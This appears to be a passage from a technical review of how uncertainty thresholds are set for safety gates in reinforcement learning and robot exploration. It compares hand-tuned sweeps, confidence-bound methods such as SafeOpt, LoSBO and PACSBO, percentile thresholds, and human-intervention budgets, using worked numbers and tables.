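More importantly, Shithil and Liu report success rates for the shifted thresholds but not counts of unsafe events. Success rates describe the policy at the end of training, while unsafe events happen throughout, and one can change a lot when the other barely changes. On the block task, adding the uncertainty threshold to the risk threshold raised success only from 77% to 81% but cut unsafe events by a third.

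The bounds on the change in success are also too loose to show whether the exact threshold matters on the two simulated tasks. Removing the uncertainty threshold lowers success by four percentage points on each task, a relative drop of 5% to 6%. That is less than the 8% and 9% that Shithil and Liu treat as small, so a test with these bounds could not have distinguished a slightly wrong uncertainty threshold from a missing one. The USB result is more informative because removing the uncertainty threshold lowers success by 17 percentage points, while shifting both thresholds by 20% changes success by less than 5%.

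Research on efficient exploration shows a similar tolerance within a task and much larger differences between tasks. Dodeja, Schmeckpeper and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, started with a robot policy that already worked moderately well and trained a second policy to correct its actions. The robot uses the original action when uncertainty is below τ and adds the correction when it is above. High uncertainty therefore permits exploration here, whereas in a safety gate it prevents it. The threshold shrinks as training proceeds:

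> τ = U · exp(−t/D)

U is the starting threshold, t is the number of steps so far, and D sets how slowly the threshold falls. With U = 0.5 and D = 200,000, the threshold is 0.18 after 200,000 steps and 0.05 after about 460,000.

Dodeja and colleagues compared this schedule with a constant threshold and with one that stopped shrinking at a minimum above zero. Shrinking the threshold to zero gave the most stable learning. The constant threshold kept the robot close to its original performance, because the second policy could never correct actions the first was confident about. This result doesn't count against using a constant threshold in a safety gate, because there the agent gains freedom as its uncertainty falls.

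Results were similar for any D between 300,000 and 500,000, and the researchers call their method robust to this setting. Yet the values of D they chose for different tasks and policies range from 75,000 to 1 million. When the score was the distance to the nearest training example, their starting thresholds ranged from 0.000001 to 0.0025. With ensemble variance, the range was only 0.2 to 0.5. A good value doesn't have to be exact, but it may not suit the next task.

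Larger changes to the threshold matter a great deal even within one task. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot that either carries out a manoeuvre or falls back on a cautious alternative. Its collision rate rose from 7.2% to 35.2% across the range of thresholds tested. Replacing one common uncertainty score with another changed the accuracy of its actions by less than about half a percentage point, so the choice of threshold mattered much more than the choice of score in this experiment.

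Published comparisons can make hand tuning look easier than it is. *TubeDAgger* (2025) compares three methods for deciding when an expert should take over, and reports each method's reward at the best thresholds found in a sweep of each environment. On a simple pendulum, all three reach the same score of 1,000. These scores reflect performance after tuning, which may be far better than what a designer gets from a first guess.

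*CubeDAgger* (Kobayashi, 2026) shows that a first guess at the threshold can work badly. Kobayashi ran Menda and colleagues' method on three simulated robots with close to its recommended settings, including a distance limit of 1. The agent often departed from the expert's actions, and scores dropped sharply. With the limit at 0.1, the expert was in control most of the time and scores stayed high, but the agent explored so little that its policy later coped less well with disturbances.

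Kobayashi also tried the recommended settings on a real four-legged robot that scoops up balls with a net. The agent took control early and moved wrongly. The human expert exaggerated commands to regain control, and the sudden switches led to collisions with walls. Kobayashi stopped after one trial. As supporters of hand tuning would expect, the trial exposed the bad setting, but only after the robot had hit the walls.

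### Training the model to fit the threshold

Kobayashi argues that the threshold is hard to choose in advance because nobody knows how much the members of an ensemble will disagree after training. He instead chooses the threshold first and trains the ensemble to fit it. For each recorded state and each dimension of the action, training pulls the member furthest from the expert's action to within the threshold. It also keeps the members from all matching the expert exactly, since an ensemble without any disagreement couldn't measure uncertainty. A penalty enforces both limits, and the program adjusts the penalty's weight during training.

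Suppose the threshold is a standard deviation of 0.1. If every ensemble member's action is within 0.1 of the expert's, the standard deviation of their actions cannot exceed 0.1, so the gate is open at that state. The designer can therefore set the threshold by judging from the robot itself how large an error in its action is acceptable, rather than by guessing how much the members will disagree.

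In simulation, policies trained with the constraint were clearly more robust than those trained with the same gate but no constraint, and scores during data collection were similar. Kobayashi's full method replaces the gate with a weighted compromise between the agent's and the expert's actions.

However, the constraint applies only to recorded states. It does not ensure that disagreement will exceed 0.1 in an unfamiliar and dangerous state, where the gate has to close. It also requires an expert's action for every state in the training data, which an agent that learns from rewards alone does not have.

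### What a sweep costs

The main objection to hand tuning is that a sweep needs failures, which the gate is meant to prevent. Shithil and Liu used 50 failed attempts per task. On the USB arm, that is nearly the number of unsafe events in a whole training session without a gate. Using both thresholds prevents 17 more unsafe events per session than using the risk threshold alone. If the failures served only to set the thresholds, after three sessions the sweep would have prevented more failures than it used.

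Running 100 attempts is reasonable for a robot arm and a USB connector. They take at most 20 minutes of movement, and Shithil and Liu recorded another 250 failures in which the arm got stuck between two ports, to check that uncertainty falls as data accumulate. Fifty real failures before the gate has a threshold would be unacceptable for a car or a surgical robot. The same difficulty arises in a chemistry laboratory. To calibrate the switch that hands control to another policy, *SAFE-CHEM* first ran the robot without any intervention and sorted its attempts into completed and failed ones.

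Repeating the learning process for every threshold value takes far more training than sweeping the values over recorded attempts. Menda and colleagues tested 15 settings on HalfCheetah, ran each 100 times, and collected one episode in each of seven rounds, for a total of 10,500 training episodes. That many is practical only in simulation. But the sweep shows only which recorded actions the gate would have stopped, not which states the agent would have reached instead or what it would have learned there.

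Fifty failures also give only a rough estimate of how well a gate works. If it detects 41 of the 50, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 69% to 90%. The estimate for the winning pair is also likely to be too favourable, because a sweep picks the pair that happened to do best on those attempts.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) shows how serious this can be in a neighbouring field. It describes an automatic judge of AI answers that passes uncertain cases to GPT-6. The researchers repeatedly drew a small set of labelled cases, used it to choose a threshold, and tested the threshold on the remaining cases. When they chose by measured performance alone, the threshold lost more than two points in 40% to 50% of draws, however many labels they used. This method kept selecting thresholds that only just met the two-point limit on the sample, so about half of them failed on new cases.

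A more cautious rule, based on a lower bound for performance, reduced this to about 5% with 96 labels. Choosing separate thresholds for the two sources of test cases reduced it further, to 0.6%. A designer who tunes by hand therefore needs a safety margin as well as enough data. Conformal methods, covered in a later section, build in such a margin. The best threshold also ranged from 0.5 to 0.9 on the same cases, depending only on which fallback the judge used. Replacing a robot's recovery policy may therefore require a new sweep even if nothing else changes.

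Supporters of hand tuning reply that the failures can happen in simulation. In *Poke and Strike* (2025), a robot explores an object to estimate properties such as friction before it attempts the task. The researchers ran the task 100 times in simulation and found that the robot tended to succeed when uncertainty was low and fail when it was high. A designer can use such runs to choose a threshold without breaking anything. Wendl and colleagues already obtain their safe policy from simulators or old data, which could also supply the trials needed to test a range of thresholds.

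A designer can also start a sweep in simulation from a sensible scale. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) supplements its sweep of each environment with reference values based on the rewards, although its threshold is on predicted value rather than uncertainty. Similar reference values would save a designer from searching across many orders of magnitude.

Simulation helps only if the scores behave the same way there as on the real machine. On the USB arm, stray objects and rearranged cables more than doubled the misses, and moving from a simulator to a real workbench may well be a larger change. A threshold from simulation is therefore safer as a starting point for a few closely supervised real trials than as a final setting.

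Old logs come from the real machine but have gaps. If a gate was already in use, the log has no outcomes for the actions the gate blocked, so the designer cannot tell which of those interruptions were false alarms. If a careful operator produced the log, it may contain very few failures. The designer can then count how often a threshold would have interrupted safe behaviour, but has almost no data for estimating misses.

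## Deriving the threshold from a confidence bound

When the gate's threshold is tuned by hand, the agent fails some number of times before the threshold is set. Another approach to safe exploration derives the threshold from a theorem. The designer states how irregular the unknown function may be and how noisy its measurements are. A formula then gives an interval that contains the true value with a chosen probability, and the agent may act only if the whole interval is in the safe range. This approach is meant for systems where even the first failure is unacceptable, so it has to work without a tuning phase.

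### From a Gaussian process to a safe set

Gaussian-process regression starts with a kernel k(x, x′), which specifies how closely the function's values at two inputs are related. The kernel is typically 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A length scale sets how quickly it falls. After one measurement y₁ at input x₁, with noise variance λ, the prediction for any input x is

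> μ(x) = k(x, x₁) · y₁ / (1 + λ)
>
> σ²(x) = 1 − k(x, x₁)² / (1 + λ)

Suppose y₁ = 2 and λ = 0.01. At x₁, the mean is 1.98 and the standard deviation is 0.10. At a nearby input with k = 0.9, they are 1.78 and 0.44, and far away they are 0 and 1. With more measurements, matrices replace the single numbers, but σ still depends only on where the measurements were taken, not on their values.

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, applies this to Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the best input of an unknown function in few trials. For example, the input x might be the settings of a robot's controller, and f(x) might be the robot's performance with those settings. The algorithm must never try settings that perform below a safety limit h. Its gate therefore acts once per trial rather than once per movement.

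The algorithm needs at least one input that is known to be safe, and a Lipschitz constant L, which is an upper limit on how steeply f can rise or fall. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, describe each round as follows:

1. Form the interval μ(x) ± βσ(x) for every input, and keep only the part that also lies within all earlier intervals.
2. Take the lower end of the interval at each input already in the safe set. Subtract L times the distance to a new input. If the result is at least h, add the new input to the safe set.
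3. Within the safe set, mark the inputs that could be the best, and those that could enlarge the set if their true value were at the top of the interval.
4. Try the marked input with the widest interval, and add the measurement to the data.

Suppose h = 0, and a safe input has μ = 1.2 and σ = 0.4. With β = 2, the lower confidence bound μ − βσ is 0.4, so if L = 2, every input within 0.2 of it is also safe. With β = 3, the bound is 0 and the safe set cannot grow from this input.

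A variant that is popular in robotics does without L and accepts any input whose own interval clears the limit. Its condition, μ − βσ ≥ h, can be rearranged into a gate on uncertainty:

> σ(x) ≤ (μ(x) − h) / β

The uncertainty threshold τ is now the predicted safety margin divided by β, so it varies by input. With β = 2, τ is 0.6 where the predicted margin is 1.2, and 0.1 where the margin is 0.2. Shithil and Liu's robot arm has separate thresholds for risk and uncertainty, whereas this rule allows more uncertainty where the predicted risk is lower. The rule replaces the designer's choice of τ with a choice of β.

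### The confidence multiplier

Fiedler and colleagues take their formula for β from results in Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis:

> β = ‖f‖ + (R/√λ) · √(2 ln(det(I + K/λ)/δ))

- ‖f‖ is the norm of the unknown function, a measure of its size and roughness. In practice the designer supplies an upper bound B.
- R limits the measurement noise, whose tails must be no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R.
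- λ is the noise variance that the regression assumes.
- K is the table of kernel values between all pairs of inputs measured so far, and I is the identity matrix of the same size. The determinant, det, grows as measurements accumulate.
- δ is the permitted probability that the true function ever leaves the interval, at any input and after any number of measurements.

(The paper's next line of algebra counts the logarithm of the determinant only half as much, so the printed formula probably lacks a square root. It gives the larger β, which errs on the side of caution.)

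In most of the paper's simulations, R, λ and δ are all 0.01 and the norm is 10. The second term is then 0.43 after one measurement and at most 1.4 after twenty, so β is between 10.4 and 11.4, and nearly all of it comes from the norm.

That is far above the usual value of 2. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within two standard deviations of its mean, but this figure applies to a single input and assumes that the function was drawn at random from the Gaussian process. SafeOpt's guarantee is for one fixed function and has to hold at every input throughout the run.

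The norm is defined on a set of functions called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which contains weighted sums of kernel bumps and their limits. For a sum with weights α₁, α₂, … at centres x₁, x₂, …, the squared norm is the sum of αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs. A single bump of height 1 has norm 1, and a bump of height 10 has norm 10. Roughness also increases the norm. If two nearby inputs have k = 0.9, a function with the value 1 at both can have a norm as low as 1.03, but a function with the value 1 at one and −1 at the other has a norm of at least 4.47.

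Without measurement noise, R is 0 and the formula reduces to β = ‖f‖, so a fixed β of 2 is more than enough for a function of norm 1. Multiplying a function by c multiplies its norm by |c|, so if the designer makes every reward ten times larger, the norm becomes 10 and the theorem requires β = 10. The standard deviation does not change, because it doesn't depend on the measured values. At the nearby input from the earlier example, σ is 0.44, so the interval for β = 2 still extends only 0.89 on either side of the prediction. A prediction error of 0.4, which was within the interval before the scaling, becomes an error of 4, which is outside it.

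A fixed β therefore depends on reward scale just as a fixed τ does, although here theory gives the exact conversion. The designer can also multiply the kernel and the noise variance by 100, which makes σ ten times larger and brings the norm back to 1, but this requires knowing how large the function is.

### What guessed multipliers do

Fiedler and colleagues found no implementation of SafeOpt that calculated β from a valid bound. Published versions fixed it at 2, 3 or 4, which voids the safety guarantee. The researchers accept that such values have worked on real machines. But finding β by trial and error means returning to hand tuning, and assuming a value makes the method cautious optimisation without a safety guarantee.

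To find out how often β = 2 fails, they generated 100 random functions of norm 10 and, for each function, drew 10,000 noisy data sets of 100 measurements each. On average, a function left the interval at one or more inputs in 2,727 of its 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, larger than the average, so the failures must have been concentrated on some of the functions. The test was also severe, because the interval had to hold from −2 to 2 but the measurements came only from inputs between 0 and 1.

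A function can leave its confidence interval without causing an accident, because SafeOpt might never try an input where the interval is wrong. Measuring how often accidents happen therefore requires running the algorithm itself. In a test on one function, with the safety limit slightly below the function's average value, SafeOpt with β = 2 tried an unsafe input in 2,862 of 10,000 runs. When β was calculated from the formula, no runs were unsafe with the correct norm of 10, but 1,338 were unsafe with a norm of 2.5.

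The table gives the results for all 100 functions. The last column shows the function's value at the input the algorithm considers best, on a scale where the safety limit is 0% and the true maximum is 100%. LoSBO is the researchers' own alternative, explained below.

| | Runs that never start | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
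| Norm set to 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Norm set to 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0 | 0 | 82.45% |
| Norm set to 20 | 68.34% | 0 | 0 | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0 | 0 | 90.90% |

The counts of 2,862 and 1,338 match the rates for the worst of the hundred functions. On average, β = 2 led to an unsafe input in about one run in 25. With the norm set to 2.5, the average is below the declared 1%. This low average doesn't make the wrong norm acceptable, because the guarantee applies to each function separately. A designer has only one function and cannot know whether it is a bad one.

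The correct norm kept the runs safe, but almost a third of them never started. Doubling the norm raised this to more than two thirds. After one measurement, σ at the starting point is about 0.10. With β = 10.4, the lower end of the interval is about 1.0 below the mean, so no new input counts as safe unless the start is at least that far above the limit. The required margin is 2.0 with a norm of 20, but only 0.2 with β = 2. Measuring the same point again shrinks σ, but each run had only 20 trials.

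There were also no unsafe inputs in the million runs with the correct norm, although δ allowed 1%, so the formula is evidently much more cautious than these functions required. Choosing a very large norm to be safe would make it even more cautious, and it is hard to say what counts as very large. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of writing the norm and found none that turns realistic knowledge about a machine into a number.

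The kernel also has to be right. When the regression assumed a length scale four times too long, the formula no longer prevented accidents, even with the correct norm. The paper reports unsafe runs in 12.57% of cases overall but only 943 in 10,000 (9.43%) for the worst function. These figures can't both be right, since the worst function's rate can't be below the average, but both are far above 1%.

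### Replacing the norm with a limit on slope

The researchers' first reply, Real-β-SafeOpt, simply uses the formula in place of a guess. It produced the rows of the table in which the designer states a norm, so it is only as safe as that statement. Their second reply, LoSBO, takes the norm out of the safety rule. If y is the measurement at a tried input, a new input joins the safe set when

> y − E − L · distance ≥ h

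where E is the largest possible measurement error. The proof takes one line. The true value at the tried input is at least y − E, and f can fall by at most L times the distance on the way to the new one. With y = 1, E = 0.02, L = 2 and h = 0, every input within 0.49 is safe.

The Gaussian process now only determines which safe input to try next. A poor β or a wrong kernel can slow the search but cannot cause an accident, so the designer can tune them during the run. The guarantee is also deterministic rather than probabilistic. In the simulations, LoSBO with β = 2 had no unsafe runs, almost always started, and performed better than SafeOpt with the correct norm.

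LoSBO's success depends on L, and the simulations set L 10% above the steepest slope of the true function. This is impossible for an unknown machine, and estimating the slope from trials would require trials that are already safe. If the true L in the example were 4 rather than 2, the value at a distance of 0.49 could be as low as −0.98. E must also be chosen by judgement, because normally distributed noise has no largest possible error. There is also no proof that LoSBO will explore well.

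L grows with the reward scale exactly as the norm does, but an engineer can interpret L. Somebody who knows the machine can dispute the claim that performance changes by at most two points per degree, but not the claim that the norm is at most 10.

### Estimating the norm from data

In *PACSBO*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) keep the norm but estimate it during the run. The norm of the Gaussian process's mean approaches the true norm from below, so using it as the estimate would make β too small. Instead, they train a neural network to predict the true norm from the mean's norm and from how densely the algorithm has sampled. They then check the prediction against thousands of random functions that pass through the measurements, allowing for noise. The prediction must be at least the average norm of these functions plus a margin that accounts for the finite number drawn. If the prediction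 never reaches that level, the program multiplies it by a safety factor.

In an example with a true norm of 1, the required level fell from 5.71 with 5 measurements to 2.96 with 20 and 1.71 with 50. In another example, with a true norm of 2, PACSBO explored faster than SafeOpt did with an assumed norm of 10. PACSBO also stayed safe, while SafeOpt with an assumed norm of 0.4 did not. On a real pendulum, PACSBO tuned the controller without a failure in 15 samples. The theorem covers only the estimate of the norm, and the researchers left a proof of safety to later work.

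The theorem assumes that the true norm is no larger than the average norm of the random functions, and that average depends on how the designer generates them. Each function in the example is a sum of 100 kernel bumps. The measurements fix some of the weights, and the program draws the others at random between −1 and 1. A hundred such random weights alone give a norm of about √(100/3), or 5.8, so the level of 5.71 after 5 measurements mostly reflects the designer's settings. If the rewards were ten times larger, the weights fixed by the data would grow, but the random ones would not. The method therefore still depends on a guess about the scale of the rewards early in a run, when the estimate matters most.

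A year later, *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) provided a safety proof. Its method sorts the norms of 1,000 random functions, discards some of the largest, and uses either the largest remaining norm or a neural network's estimate, whichever is higher. At the paper's settings, the theorem permits discarding nearly 80 norms. The method calculates norms for small regions around the tried inputs as well as for the whole range. A function is often smoother where it is safe, so a local norm can be smaller and allow faster exploration.

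The proof shows, with 99% confidence in the draw of random functions, that the norm estimate is high enough with a probability of at least 90% and that a whole run is safe with a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. With a known norm, SafeOpt is safe with a probability of at least 99% at the same δ. Estimating the norm instead raises the permitted chance of an unsafe run from 1% to about 11%.

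In a test on 200 functions with norms from 1 to 10, the norm estimate was too low for only two. The test favoured the method because its functions were random sums of kernel functions, like those the method generates for comparison. The norms tested were also all below about 13, which is the norm that 500 random weights between −1 and 1 give before the data constrain them.

A more demanding test used six simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to controlling a four-legged walker. The researchers trained a policy in one version of each task, then changed the conditions, for instance by adding wind. The algorithm then had to learn a constant correction of one to eight numbers. It stayed safe and improved the reward on all six tasks. SafeOpt with a small assumed norm often broke the safety limit, while a large norm mostly led to slow exploration or an early stop. On a real pendulum, all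 30 trials were safe.

The proof assumes that the norm of the real function and the norms of the random ones are independent draws from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues concede that nobody has access to the distribution from which nature drew the real function, so the assumption amounts to a prior belief about it. They reply that a norm fixed in advance is also a prior belief, and one that measurements cannot correct. (A later section covers another correction, in which online conformal prediction adjusts SafeOpt's intervals during the run.)

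### Multipliers in deep reinforcement learning

SafeOpt can handle only a handful of settings because it has to compare all inputs on a grid. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to policies with hundreds of thousands of parameters. Here the unknown function is the system's dynamics, which determine the next state. A policy counts as safe if its expected cost stays within a budget even under the worst model within βσ of the mean prediction. The agent first explores where its model is least certain and later pursues the reward.

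The theory again assumes a known bound on the norm, from which β follows. Here too, a larger, more cautious β requires more exploration. The number of exploration episodes in the theorem grows at least as fast as the fourth power of β, so doubling β multiplies it by at least 16.

The experiments do not use this β. For two small tasks with Gaussian processes, the program simulates several trajectories, drawing each next state from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and takes the trajectory with the highest cost as the worst case. The number of trajectories therefore determines the safety margin, as β would. The largest of 10 normal draws is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 100 is 2.5 above. Because the program makes a fresh draw at every step, the deviations also partly cancel out, whereas a wrong model can err in the same direction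 throughout. The agent nevertheless incurred no safety costs in ten episodes on either task, while a version that ignored σ did incur them.

For robots that navigate from camera images, As and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks. They add a penalty to the predicted cost of each step, equal to the ensemble disagreement times a weight λ. A suitable weight would make the prediction reliably pessimistic, but they "treat λ as a hyper-parameter" and choose it by hand. They first collect data for 200,000 steps without the penalty, because a randomly initialised network cannot keep an agent safe. After that, their agent broke the cost limit much less than the methods they compared it with, though it earned slightly less reward than the best of them.

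The safe-fallback algorithm of Wendl and colleagues penalises uncertainty in the same way, and their safety theorem specifies the weight:

> weight = C · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √n) · β / σ_noise

C is the larger of the maximum cost per step and a bound on the kernel, γ is the discount factor, n is the number of state variables, and σ_noise is the standard deviation of the noise in the dynamics. The formula accounts for several of the effects that make a hand-set threshold hard to transfer. For example, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the weight eleven times larger. If C is the maximum cost, multiplying all costs and the budget by ten also multiplies the weight by ten, so the gate's decisions stay the same.

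The resulting weight can be very large. It is about 53,000 with C = 1, γ = 0.99, β = 10, a noise of 0.1 and the USB arm's 19 sensor readings as state variables. An uncertainty of 0.001 would then add 53 to the predicted cost of every step. With a budget of 25, the fallback would act almost all the time, and the agent would learn little beyond what the fallback already does.

Wendl and colleagues also use an ensemble of neural networks, taking the standard deviation of its predictions as σ. The theorem still applies if some β makes the ensemble's intervals valid everywhere, but the norm formula gives β only for a Gaussian process. They mention that recalibrating the model on data after training can produce valid intervals, and report that ensembles gave reliable uncertainty estimates. Their agent stayed within its safety budget in all five simulated transfer tasks and in five training runs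 on a real remote-controlled race car. These results are good evidence for the combination of gate and fallback, but they cannot confirm that the chosen β makes the ensemble's intervals valid everywhere.

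## Setting the threshold at a percentile of observed uncertainty

To set the threshold τ at a percentile, the designer chooses a percentage, and the program calculates τ from uncertainty scores it has already recorded. For the 90th percentile of 1,000 scores, it sorts them from lowest to highest and sets τ to the 900th. The gate closes on any new state with a higher score, or about one in ten new states if they resemble the recorded ones. This method doesn't require the failed attempts that a sweep does, or a bound on an unknown function.

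### Why a change of units makes no difference

When a designer makes every reward ten times larger, a hand-set variance threshold of 0.5 has to become 50. A percentile threshold makes this correction automatically. If the 900th score was 0.5, it is now 50, and the same 100 states lie above it. The same is true of any strictly increasing function g, which is one that always turns a larger score into a larger result:

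> u > τ exactly when g(u) > g(τ)

Applying a strictly increasing function g leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so the 900th score, τ, remains the 900th, and its new value is g(τ). Switching from a variance to a standard deviation, or from a probability to log-odds, therefore doesn't change which states the gate flags.

This works only if the same function applies to every score. Raising the discount factor, for example, adds more error to states early in a long episode than to states near its end, so it can change their order. The percentile then flags different states, although the share it flags stays the same. Retraining the network can also reorder the scores, and the program has to recompute them after retraining before it takes a new percentile.

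### A test on five Atari games

In 2021, İlhan and colleagues compared a threshold set at a percentile with one set by hand. Their student agent learned each game over 5 million steps and could ask a teacher for an action up to 25,000 times. A separate network learned to imitate the teacher's answers so the student could reuse them later. This design comes from *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2021). The uncertainty score was the variance of the imitation network's outputs over 100 dropout samples. If the score was below the threshold τ, the student could take the imitated action instead of a random exploratory one.

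In the hand-set version, τ was 0.01 in all five games. The researchers chose this value after brief trial runs on the same games. They call this a critical disadvantage that the results do not reflect. In the percentile version, the program set τ to the 90th percentile of the uncertainty scores for all stored states where the network reproduced the teacher's action. The two versions were otherwise the same. The table shows averages over three runs, with standard deviations for the game scores.

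| Game | Final score, τ = 0.01 | Final score, 90th percentile | Correctly reused actions, τ = 0.01 | Correctly reused actions, 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 1,128 ± 27 | 1,118 ± 59 | 70.1% | 72.4% |
| Freeway | 32.1 ± 0.1 | 32.3 ± 0.1 | 93.0% | 93.5% |
| Pong | 9.4 ± 3.5 | 10.5 ± 0.4 | 79.8% | 75.1% |
| Q\*bert | 2,435 ± 55 | 2,359 ± 372 | 80.4% | 78.9% |
| Seaquest | 8,054 ± 936 | 7,851 ± 557 | 73.0% | 76.3% |

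The percentile did about as well as the hand-set value and needed no trial runs to find τ, although three runs per game are too few to detect a moderate difference. In four games it produced a threshold close to 0.01. In Pong the threshold was clearly different, and it must have been looser, because the student reused advice on 0.93% of steps instead of 0.52%. This gave the student a head start in learning but raised the number of wrongly imitated actions from about 5,250 to 11,600. A wrong move in Pong loses at most a point, but loosening a safety gate this much could cause serious harm.

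The experiment tests one percentile across several games, but not across different reward scales. The score is a variance of action probabilities, which cannot exceed 0.25 whatever the rewards are, and the program also clipped all rewards to between −1 and +1. This may be why a single hand-set value worked in all five games. İlhan and colleagues suggest that the percentile could perform much better than a hand-set value in very different tasks, but they did not test this.

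The program also computed its percentile from states used to train the network. Uncertainty estimates tend to be lower for such states than for new ones, so the threshold probably flags more than 10% of new states, even when those states are ordinary. Computing the percentile from states held out of training would avoid this.

The percentile is most useful in the researchers' full method, which retrains the imitation network whenever the student collects 2,500 new pieces of advice, because resetting τ by hand each time would be very hard.

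### Percentiles of recent scores

In *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sahir, Das and colleagues (2022) set the threshold at a percentile of the student's uncertainty about its own value estimates. This uncertainty does depend on the reward scale. The program stores between 200 and 10,000 past uncertainty scores, and the student asks the teacher when its current score is above the 70th percentile of the stored scores. In ten runs on each of the same five games, the results did not differ significantly from those of İlhan and colleagues' full method.

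Wei, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Aware Training for Agent-Agnostic Action Advising in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a sliding queue, which holds only the latest 200 scores. Their score measures how far a state's learned features are from the average of the states seen so far. They argue that no fixed distance can suit environments with different feature spaces, whereas the queue length and the percentile can stay the same. They used the 70th percentile in all eight of their environments, and their agent had the best overall learning curve in each. However, they did not compare the queue with a fixed threshold, so the credit may belong to other parts of the method. (Their printed formula gives familiar states higher scores, the reverse of a distance, so it probably omits a step. A percentile cannot correct a reversed score, because it depends entirely on the order.)

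With a short queue, the high uncertainty of unfamiliar states soon counts as normal. On the USB arm, 200 scores cover 20 seconds. Suppose recent scores are all about 0.1, and the arm then enters a region where they are all about 1. The gate is closed for the first 60 steps. By then the new scores fill 30% of the queue, and the 70th percentile starts to rise into their range. After 200 steps, the gate is open about 70% of the time, even if the arm has learned nothing about the region.

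The queue also keeps interrupting an agent that has mastered its task, because about 30% of recent scores are always above the 70th percentile. In Wei and colleagues' experiments the interruptions soon end, because each agent is allowed only 25,000 requests per Atari game and would use them up in about 83,000 steps at that rate. A safety gate has to keep working for as long as the agent explores, so the interruptions would continue. Sahir and colleagues suggest starting near the 50th percentile and moving towards the 100th during training, which would reduce the needless requests but require the designer to guess how quickly the agent will learn.

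### Thresholds from human interventions

The percentage can also come from the time a person has available. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) trains robots that ask a human supervisor to take over. The supervisor states an intervention budget, the share of time steps at which the robot may ask. With a budget of 1%, the program sets one threshold for novelty and one for risk, each at the 99th percentile of scores from states the robot has already visited. Novelty is measured by ensemble disagreement about the action, and risk is one minus a learned, discounted probability of completing the task.

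The robot asks for help if either score exceeds its threshold. If the two scores flag the same states, it asks on 1% of steps, but if they flag entirely different states, it asks on 2%. The person then keeps control until the robot's proposed action is close to their own and the risk is below its median. This stricter condition for returning control prevents rapid switching, but it also lengthens each intervention. Hoque and colleagues define the supervisor's total burden as

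> number of handovers × (switching time + actions per intervention)

If the switching time is 20 steps and each intervention lasts 30 actions, ten handovers take 500 steps. The budget limits only the number of handovers, so it controls the total burden only when the switching time is much longer than the interventions.

In one study, ten participants each supervised three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task. ThriftyDAgger improved the participants' performance by 58% and the robots' by 80% compared with the next best algorithm. The method also uses a new risk score, so the percentile thresholds may explain only part of the improvement.

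*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) bases its threshold on moments when a human driver judged that the agent was in danger. The driver watched a learning program steer a car between stationary vehicles and took over whenever the situation looked unsafe. At each takeover, the program recorded the ensemble's disagreement. The threshold is the average of the last quarter of these records, because by then the program was most like the finished one.

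Kelly and colleagues used this threshold to assess where the finished program could be trusted, and left its use as a gate to future work. An average would make a lax gate. If the last four takeovers happened at scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, the threshold is 0.4, and the gate would have stayed open in two of the four situations where the driver took over. A low percentile of the takeover scores would catch more of them. The method also depends on a person who watches constantly and reacts quickly.

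Kelly and colleagues contrast their method with an earlier one, confidence-based autonomy, in which the robot asks for a demonstration if the current state is too far from its training examples. That method set the distance limit at three times the average distance between neighbouring examples, a choice they call ad hoc. *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (2014) argues against using a single threshold on the robot's confidence in its choice of action. In one example, a threshold that suits one class of actions marks 42% of the cases in another class as uncertain, so the robot would request many demonstrations it does not need. The paper instead calculates a separate threshold for each class from the confidence values of misclassified cases.

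The same objection applies to a percentile of all scores. If the USB arm's scores are always higher during insertion than in free movement, nearly all the alarms will come during insertion, and the gate may fail to flag a state that is very unusual for free movement. A separate percentile for each phase would correct this but would also force alarms in a phase that is entirely safe.

### The mean plus a number of standard deviations

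Some designers set the threshold at the mean of the recorded scores plus k standard deviations instead of at a percentile. This threshold also adapts when all scores are multiplied by a constant, but unlike a percentile, it flags a share of states that depends on the shape of the distribution. With k = 2, it flags 2.3% of scores from a normal distribution and 5.0% from an exponential distribution, in which low scores are common and high ones increasingly rare. An exponential distribution's standard deviation equals its mean, so if both are 1, the threshold is 3 and the share above it is e⁻³. For other shapes, the share can be anything up to 20%.

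Switching from standard deviations to variances, which squares the scores, also changes which states the gate flags. For the exponential scores, it reduces the flagged share from 5.0% to 3.7%. A single extreme score also has a large effect. If 999 scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, adding one score of 1,000 raises the threshold from 2 to about 64. The same addition would move a percentile threshold by at most one place in the ranking.

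*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses this kind of threshold for an agent that learns from recorded data alone. The agent practises in a simulator made of four learned models. If the largest distance between any two models' predictions exceeds the threshold, the simulated attempt ends with a penalty. The researchers computed the mean and standard deviation from the recorded data, but tuned k separately for each dataset, in steps of 5. They chose their settings by running policies in the actual task, so they were still tuning the threshold by hand, although k is more convenient to tune than the raw threshold.

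They also tested the effect of the threshold on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot:

| Threshold, relative to the largest disagreement in the data | Return in the learned simulator | Return in the actual task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,315 | 2,082 |
| 0.2 | 2,480 | 3,244 |
| 0.5 | 3,075 | 3,360 |
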